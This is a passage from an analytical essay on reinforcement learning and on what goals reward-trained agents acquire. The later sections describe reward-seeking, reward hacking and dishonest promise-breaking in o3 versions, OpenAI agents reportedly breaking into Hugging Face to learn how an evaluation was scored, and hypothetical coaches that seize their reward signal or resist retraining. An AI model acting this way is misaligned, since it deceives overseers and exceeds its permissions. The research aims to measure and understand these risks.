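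Liu concludes that reinforcement learning "cannot widen the reasoning frontier". The theorem doesn't establish this for real models, because it assumes that the list of strategies is fixed and that training changes only how often the model uses each. A model that learned a new strategy, or learned to recognise which problems need geometry, would violate these assumptions. Liu also names exceptions. For example, if one strategy is at least as good as all the others on every problem, the model can use it more often without doing worse on any problem.

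*AuXSpec* (2026) reports that reinforcement learning clearly improved a model's ability to turn descriptions of what a program should do into precise statements that a computer can check. Within 256 attempts, the trained model solved 96.3% of the problems, and the model it started from solved 85.7%. The trained model solved 33 problems that the original model did not, and missed one that the original solved.

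These results are easier to reconcile if an ability can be new even when none of its parts are. Suppose a proof has 20 steps and a pretrained model gets each right half the time. It will complete the proof about once in a million attempts, so it will almost certainly fail a test that allows 256. If training raises its success on each step to 95%, it will complete the proof 36% of the time. The model can now prove the theorem in practice, using only steps it could already take. Consistent with this, Yang's study found that nine of ten sampled steps that seemed new in the trained models' solutions also appeared in the starting models' attempts.

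The example also suggests why the training method matters. A model that succeeds once in a million attempts will almost never receive a reward for the whole proof, so it needs partial credit, easier problems to start with, or a teacher. Most of the released models that Yang examined had at most 7 billion parameters, and all had trained on competition mathematics, which their starting models already did well on. The findings are good evidence of what ordinary training did to those models, but they do not establish a limit on what reinforcement learning can do.

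### Discoveries in mathematics

In June 2026, Sutton claimed that generative AI trained by supervised learning cannot make novel discoveries. According to 金, he repeated in his July speech that the human-data approach cannot generate new knowledge. Within months, AI systems had made several important discoveries in mathematics.

In early November, a research system from the startup Physical Superintelligence proved the Aaronson–Ambainis conjecture, a long-open problem about quantum computers. The Quantum Insider's *AI-Assisted Proof Settles Longstanding Question About Quantum Speedups* (2026) reports that the system ran on an unreleased Anthropic model and found the proof on the third day. The theorem implies that a quantum computer can't answer yes-or-no questions on most random inputs with exponentially fewer looks at the data than an ordinary computer needs. Scott Aaronson, one of the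 two researchers the conjecture is named after, wrote in *Aaronson-Ambainis Conjecture proved!* (2026) that the proof checker Lean has certified the proof and that human experts have understood it.

Later that month, Sanjeev Khanna, Aaron Putterman and Junkai Song published an algorithm for finding the set of links with the smallest total weight that connects a whole network. Its running time grows in proportion to the size of the network, and it makes no random choices. Computer scientists had been looking for such an algorithm for decades. Aaronson recounts in *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen* (2026) that the three credited the main ideas to GPT-6.2 Astra and described their own part as verifying, simplifying and clarifying them.

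These results refute the broad claim that systems built on human data can only repackage what people already know. They don't refute Sutton's narrower claim, because the leading laboratories train such models by reinforcement learning as well as supervised learning. In reinforcement learning, the models learn by trial and error on problems with checkable answers, as Silver and Sutton recommended. Researchers could measure how much this stage contributed by testing the models from before it on the same problems, with the same tools and number of attempts.

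DeepMind's FunSearch, an earlier system from 2023, comes closer to testing the narrow claim. It connected a pretrained language model to a program that scored the model's suggestions, and fed the best ones back to the model, whose weights stayed fixed. FunSearch found a larger solution than any previously known for one case of the cap set problem, a puzzle about choosing as many points as possible with no three on a line. So a model can contribute to a discovery without itself learning from reward. Sutton could reply that the discovery still came from trial and error, since the system kept suggestions based on their scores. That is fair, but the trial and error happened in the system around the model, so his claim about the model's training has little practical importance.

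The discoveries are also a problem for Sutton's view that an agent must keep changing its weights. Systems like Physical Superintelligence's normally keep the model's weights fixed while they work, and rely on long reasoning, notes and repeated attempts. If this one did the same, it settled a famous problem in three days without any learning in its weights. Nobody has built an agent that reached this level of mathematics without human data. AlphaProof, the example that Silver and Sutton chose, also began with proofs written by people.

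The small pass@k studies would not have led anyone to expect these results, but they are compatible with them. A pretrained model might already have had every technique the proofs required. Someone who says that reinforcement learning only brought out a latent ability would then have to use "latent" so loosely that even the proof of an unsolved conjecture counts as latent in existing human mathematics.

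The autumn's discoveries do little to weaken LeCun's position, because a mathematician doesn't need to predict how a mug will fall. Sutton had made a similar point when speaking to Sequoia Capital before the discoveries. He said that in games and formal mathematics, people already know what each move does, so a machine can plan without learning a model of its world. A robot in an unfamiliar kitchen would have to learn such a model for itself.

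## What goals does an agent trained by reward end up with?

Sutton, LeCun and the leading laboratories disagree about how a machine should acquire its abilities, but none of their methods determines what the machine will use them for. During training, the algorithm uses reward to change the agent's policy. The agent's goal, if it has one, is whatever the finished policy steers towards, which may be something other than reward. AIXI pursues reward by definition, but the XLand agents couldn't observe their reward while they played.

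Suppose a company trains a fitness coach with the reward that Silver and Sutton suggested, which combines heart rate, sleep and steps taken. The trained coach might pursue any of three things:

- the user's health, as the company intended
- a high step count, which went along with reward in training
- the reward itself

The difference appears when a user sprains an ankle. A coach that pursues health will recommend rest, while one that pursues steps will urge the user to keep walking. A coach that pursues reward will also urge walking, unless it can edit the record of steps, in which case it will enter a million steps regardless of what the user does. If everyone in training had healthy ankles and the coaches couldn't edit the records, all three would have given the same advice and earned the same reward.

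A comment on *Physics of RL*, an essay about how training shapes a model's reasoning, describes what far more powerful coaches might do. A coach that pursues the measurements might force the user to exercise forever under threat of death, while one that pursues reward might take control of its reward signal and build a fortress around its processors.

### Reward as a shaper of habits

Turner (2022), in *Reward is not the optimization target*, argued that many researchers were wrong to assume that a sufficiently clever agent trained by reward would end up pursuing reward. He used "reward optimizer" to mean an agent that reliably prefers getting reward without doing the task to doing the task without getting reward. A cleaning robot of this kind would choose a dirty kitchen with a perfect reading on its dirt detector over a clean kitchen with the detector unplugged.

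Turner argued that the training algorithm strengthens whatever led to a rewarded action. If a robot receives a reward for putting rubbish in a bin, the algorithm might strengthen its tendency to grab rubbish that appears in the middle of the camera image. If the robot wasn't thinking about reward at the time, there are no thoughts about reward to strengthen. Turner compared this to training a robot in a blue room. Nobody expects it to end up caring about blue walls, even though the walls were blue every time it earned a reward.

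Turner agreed that training selects for agents that get a lot of reward, but pointed out that it selects equally strongly for anything that always accompanies reward. If an agent earns a reward only by reaching a certain object, and that object is the only red thing in the room, the agents that training selects could be pursuing reward, the object or redness. Similarly, evolution selected our ancestors for passing on their genes, but people mostly care about other things.

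An agent that already cares about something other than reward also has a reason to avoid becoming a reward optimizer. Suppose the robot learns that a button delivers reward directly. It can predict that pressing the button would train it to press the button again, and that it would then stop collecting rubbish. If it cares about collecting rubbish, it won't press the button. This resembles Bostrom's argument that an agent has a reason to keep its terminal goal.

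Some reinforcement learning methods are mathematically guaranteed to find the policy with the most reward. Turner objected that these guarantees require far more exploration than any real agent could survive. If the guarantees applied to people, he wrote, our brains would force us to cross the world to take cocaine because it would be so rewarding.

Turner allowed that agents might care about reward as a weaker, secondary goal. He also conceded that when an agent is trained on many kinds of task, such as solving mazes and writing sonnets, all of them might strengthen thinking about reward, while each task-specific habit is strengthened only by its own task. He acknowledged that he had not yet analysed training that begins with a pretrained language model.

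### Why a capable agent might aim at reward anyway

Both concessions apply to the language models of 2026. Their pretraining text includes material about graders and reward, so thoughts about reward don't have to arise by accident. Their developers then train them on many kinds of task.

The comparison with blue walls is also weaker for such a model, because thinking about how a program will score its answer can help it on almost every task, whereas thinking about the colour of the walls doesn't help a robot choose what to do. The simplicity of the training algorithm doesn't rule out an agent that deliberately seeks reward either, since training can produce a network that learns for itself, as it did with AdA.

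Reward-seeking has a further advantage when the scoring is flawed. Suppose a robot does 100 chores, and on five of them the dirt detector gives a higher score for hiding the mess than for cleaning it up. A robot that always cleans will lose reward on those five, so training will push it towards hiding messes. A robot that works out what the detector measures will score well on all 100.

*Fitness-Seekers*, an essay from the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, argues that reward-seeking is a natural hypothesis because reward is a simple goal that takes no unnecessary reasoning to connect to success in training. The same argument applies to related goals, which the essay groups as "fitness-seeking". This argument therefore gives more reason to expect some motive tied to success in training than to expect reward-seeking in particular.

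These arguments make reward-seeking plausible in capable language models, but they don't refute Turner's main point that an agent can collect a lot of reward without having reward as its goal. Finding out what an agent pursues therefore requires experiments.

### Missing the coin

The standard demonstration of this uses CoinRun, a video game in which a character runs and jumps through a level to reach a coin. Langosco and colleagues (2022) trained agents on levels where the coin was always at the far right. When the researchers then moved the coin, the agents still avoided obstacles skilfully but often ran past it to the right-hand end. The agents had kept their skill but pursued the wrong goal, a failure that researchers call goal misgeneralisation.

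Most modern systems train in several stages, so goals from an early stage could affect later ones. Brown and Young (2026) studied this with 108 agents in small mazes in *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*. Each agent saw an image of the maze and learned to reach an object with a particular colour and shape, such as a red cross. It earned +1 for reaching the object and −0.1 for every other step. Some agents trained on only one object, for 3 million steps, while others went on to train on a second object for another 3 million.

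Brown and Young then placed each agent in mazes with two objects and recorded which it reached first. They tested all 276 pairs of 24 objects, with 100 attempts per pair, and included objects with a colour or shape that no agent had trained on. The agents' choices were fairly consistent, even though training had never required them to choose between objects. Brown and Young gave each object a score for each agent, much like a chess rating, and the scores correctly predicted the agent's more frequent choice in 89.73% of the pairs that hadn't been used to calculate them.

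Shape usually influenced the agents more than colour did, and crosses had the strongest influence. Goals from the first stage also persisted after the second. To explain these results, Brown and Young proposed a model in which an agent gives a value to each colour and each shape, and an object's value is the sum of the two. In a simplified version, every value starts at 0, and training on an object raises the values of its colour and shape equally until they add up to 4.

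| | Red | Cross | Ring |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| After training on red crosses | 2 | 2 | 0 |
| After further training on red rings | 3 | 2 | 1 |

The agent now gives a red cross a value of 5 and a red ring a value of 4. If v is the difference between two objects' values, the agent picks the more valuable one with probability

1 / (1 + e^(−v))

Here v is 1, so the agent picks the cross about 73% of the time, even though it was trained most recently on rings. The ring shape gained little value because the agent already valued red, which left less to learn. If the first goal had been a black cross, training on red rings would have raised "ring" to 2. Brown and Young saw the same pattern in the real agents. The agents kept their values from the first stage and came to value features shared by both goals more strongly, which held back their learning of new features.

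The full model also lets some features gain value faster than others and lets training on one feature affect the value of another. It describes each agent with ten numbers, although the agents' networks have 4.8 million weights. Brown and Young fitted it to 298 agents, including 190 that trained under further conditions, most with a distracting second object in the maze. When they fitted it only to agents with one stage of training, it still predicted the choices of agents with two stages better than the alternatives they tried. A version that ignored the order of the stages did nearly as well, so order probably has a fairly small effect overall.

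The result suggests that a final round of training on the intended goal may not remove goals a household robot learned earlier. But Brown and Young used one kind of network in one kind of maze, and trained each agent only once. Their agents saw only the maze, so the study can't show whether an agent that understands its own training will pursue reward.

### Changing what a model believes about its grader

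Testing whether a trained language model pursues reward means changing what it believes about reward. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) describes a way to do this. It defines reward-seeking as the degree to which a model's behaviour depends on what it believes the grader rewards. The grader is the automatic process that scores the model's output.

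Højmark and colleagues at Apollo Research and OpenAI made two copies of a model and trained each on about 9,200 invented documents, such as news articles and company memos. In one copy's documents, the grader prefers one programming style and users prefer the opposite; in the other's, the preferences are reversed. Both copies then wrote programs. If each copy used the style that the grader preferred in its documents, the model was following the grader's preference over the users'.

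The documents must describe a conflict between the grader and the users. If they described only the grader's taste, a model that wanted to please users might guess that users shared it. The researchers also kept the grader's preference out of the prompt, because capable models may recognise such a statement as a test. To check the method, they trained three models, each to please a different known authority (the grader, users or OpenAI's leadership). On short programming tasks, the method identified the right authority for all three.

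They then applied it to versions of OpenAI's o3 saved at different points in a long run of reinforcement learning, which was meant to improve the model's abilities and included no safety training. Averaged over 14 sets of coding tasks, the later versions sided with the grader more than the earlier ones. When the documents described a conflict between two other authorities, such as users and the leadership, the results changed comparatively little across versions. So the models weren't simply becoming more responsive to every authority they had read about.

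Another test concerned honesty. The model had made its supervisor a promise that it would have to break to complete its task. One copy had learned from the documents that the grader rewards completing tasks while OpenAI's leadership prefers honesty, and the other had learned the reverse.

| Version of o3 | Broke the promise, believing the grader rewards completion | Broke the promise, believing the grader rewards honesty |
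|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% |
| Late | 87% | 9% |

Percentages can hide large differences near 0 and 100, so Højmark and colleagues compared the results of their coding tests using odds, p/(1 − p). The odds are 6.7 for the 87% and 0.1 for the 9%. Believing that the grader rewards completion therefore made the odds of breaking the promise about 68 times as high for the late version, but only about twice as high for the early version.

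The late version broke its promise nearly as often before it had read any of these documents, so the ones describing a grader who rewards completion didn't teach it to be dishonest. The documents describing a grader who rewards honesty changed its behavior much more. After reading them, it mostly kept its word, apparently because it believed that honesty would score well.

This effect may not be general. *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?* (vigji, 2026), a single coding project, repeated the experiment with Olmo 3 and did not find the effect. Olmo 3 is an open model whose developers published versions from before and after reinforcement learning with checkable rewards. Its training may have been too short or too different from o3's to produce the effect, but the result means that reinforcement learning doesn't always make a model a reward-seeker.

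### Seeking reward and cheating

Reward-seeking is easy to confuse with reward-hacking, in which an agent earns reward in a way its designers did not intend. Meinke (2026) separates them with examples in *Alex Meinke's Shortform*. A program that learned to steer a boat in circles to collect points instead of finishing the race was reward-hacking, but it had no concept of reward. A language model that decides not to fake its test results because the grader would probably notice is seeking reward without hacking it. This model behaves as its designers want as long as someone is checking.

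Learning to cheat on coding tests apparently made one model more attentive to graders in general. Højmark and colleagues tested a version of the open model gpt-oss-120b that had learned to cheat in this way, and its behaviour shifted by 86 percentage points towards the grader's preference, compared with 33 points for the ordinary model.

Meinke, one of Højmark's co-authors, thinks that today's models quite consistently become reward-seekers. He points to an incident in July 2026, when OpenAI agents in a cybersecurity evaluation broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. METR's investigation in August found that their main motive seemed to be learning how the evaluation was scored. Meinke argues that training surely hadn't rewarded breaking into Hugging Face, so the agents must have reached that plan by pursuing a high score. The incident fits this explanation well and shows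 how a reward-seeker can act in ways that nobody rewarded. It doesn't establish how common such motives are outside evaluations.

### Why varied training might favour reward-seeking

If reward-seeking grows during some training runs and not others, we need to know what makes the difference. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) borrows an idea from population genetics. How fast a behaviour spreads depends on how common it already is and how much more reward it earns than the alternatives. For a standard training algorithm, the push towards a behaviour after each batch of attempts is

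constant × share of attempts that contain it × its average advantage

Suppose a model reasons about its grader in 2% of attempts, with an average advantage of 1, and checks its arithmetic in 50% of attempts, with an average advantage of 0.1. Multiplying frequency by advantage gives 0.02 for reasoning about the grader and 0.05 for checking arithmetic, so training strengthens checking arithmetic more at first, even though its average advantage is ten times smaller. The report found that a model's behaviour before reinforcement learning helps to predict its behaviour afterwards, but that frequency and advantage together predict it better. *Toy models of initialisation effects on RL dynamics*, by the research group Geodesic, makes a similar point about starting tendencies and describes "rich-get-richer" effects.

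In December 2026, Teun van der Weij and colleagues from four organisations set out a more general framework, Trait Selection Decomposition, in Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics*. They used it to quantify the training pressures that make a trait more or less common, and checked it on several training set-ups. *Physics of RL* hypothesises that the more varied the training, the more likely reward-seeking is to emerge.

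Suppose a robot has 10,000 attempts in training. If it trains on 10 chores, it gets 1,000 attempts at each, which is plenty for learning a separate habit for every chore. With 1,000 chores, it gets only 10 attempts at each. But it can practice a strategy such as "work out what earns a high score here, and do that" in all 10,000 attempts, however many chores there are.

The essay develops this idea in a simple mathematical model. On each attempt, the agent either reasons about reward or doesn't. It has a separate skill level for each approach, which improves with practice and partly carries over to similar environments. In simulations, reward-seeking could win even if it was very rare at the start, given enough environments. Each tenfold drop in its starting probability multiplied the number of environments required by roughly the same factor.

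This result assumes that reasoning about reward brings better results on average at the start, and that skill at it carries over to new environments at least as well as direct skill at the tasks does. The model also assumes that getting better at a task directly doesn't help an agent that reasons about reward, an assumption the essay calls unrealistic. A comment on the essay adds that reward-seeking might offer little if it relied on the ordinary skills for each task, because the agent could then do better by improving those skills.

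### One terminal goal and many skills

If varied training does favour reward-seeking, the variety meant to make an agent general could also give it a single terminal goal, a high score. Such an agent might cook, write programs and run a shop, and appear to adopt each of these goals when asked, but only to score well. It would still be generally intelligent, but it would take on a new goal only if it believed a grader wanted it to. Højmark and colleagues warn that a reward-seeker's behaviour is hardest to predict when no grader is present.

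More training on varied tasks may not correct reward-seeking. A CoinRun agent that runs to the right will fail when the coin is on the left, so its designers can correct it by training it on levels with the coin in different places. But a reward-seeker that correctly guesses what the grader wants will succeed on every new task its designers add, so the training won't push it toward a different goal.

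The evidence that variety leads to a single goal is still fairly weak. The experiments on o3 compared earlier and later versions from one training run, so they support the claim that more reinforcement learning can increase reward-seeking, but they don't isolate the effect of variety. Højmark and colleagues' test doesn't distinguish a model that seeks reward for its own sake from one that pleases graders to protect some other goal, for example by avoiding retraining. A model may also think about graders when it writes programs but not when it chats.

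Working out what the owner wants and doing it is another strategy that works on every task. The robot can practice it in all 10,000 attempts too, and with perfect scoring it earns just as much reward as reward-seeking does. Seeking reward earns more only on chores where the score and the owner's wishes differ, such as those where the robot can hide the mess. The accuracy of the grading may therefore matter as much as the variety of the tasks.

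Researchers could test this directly by training copies of one model with the same amount of computing, some on ten kinds of task and some on a thousand, with accurate graders for half of the copies and flawed graders for the rest. They could then use the method of Højmark and colleagues to measure how far each copy sides with its grader. If the copies with more varied training sided with their graders more even when the grading was accurate, that would be strong evidence that variety itself produces reward-seekers.
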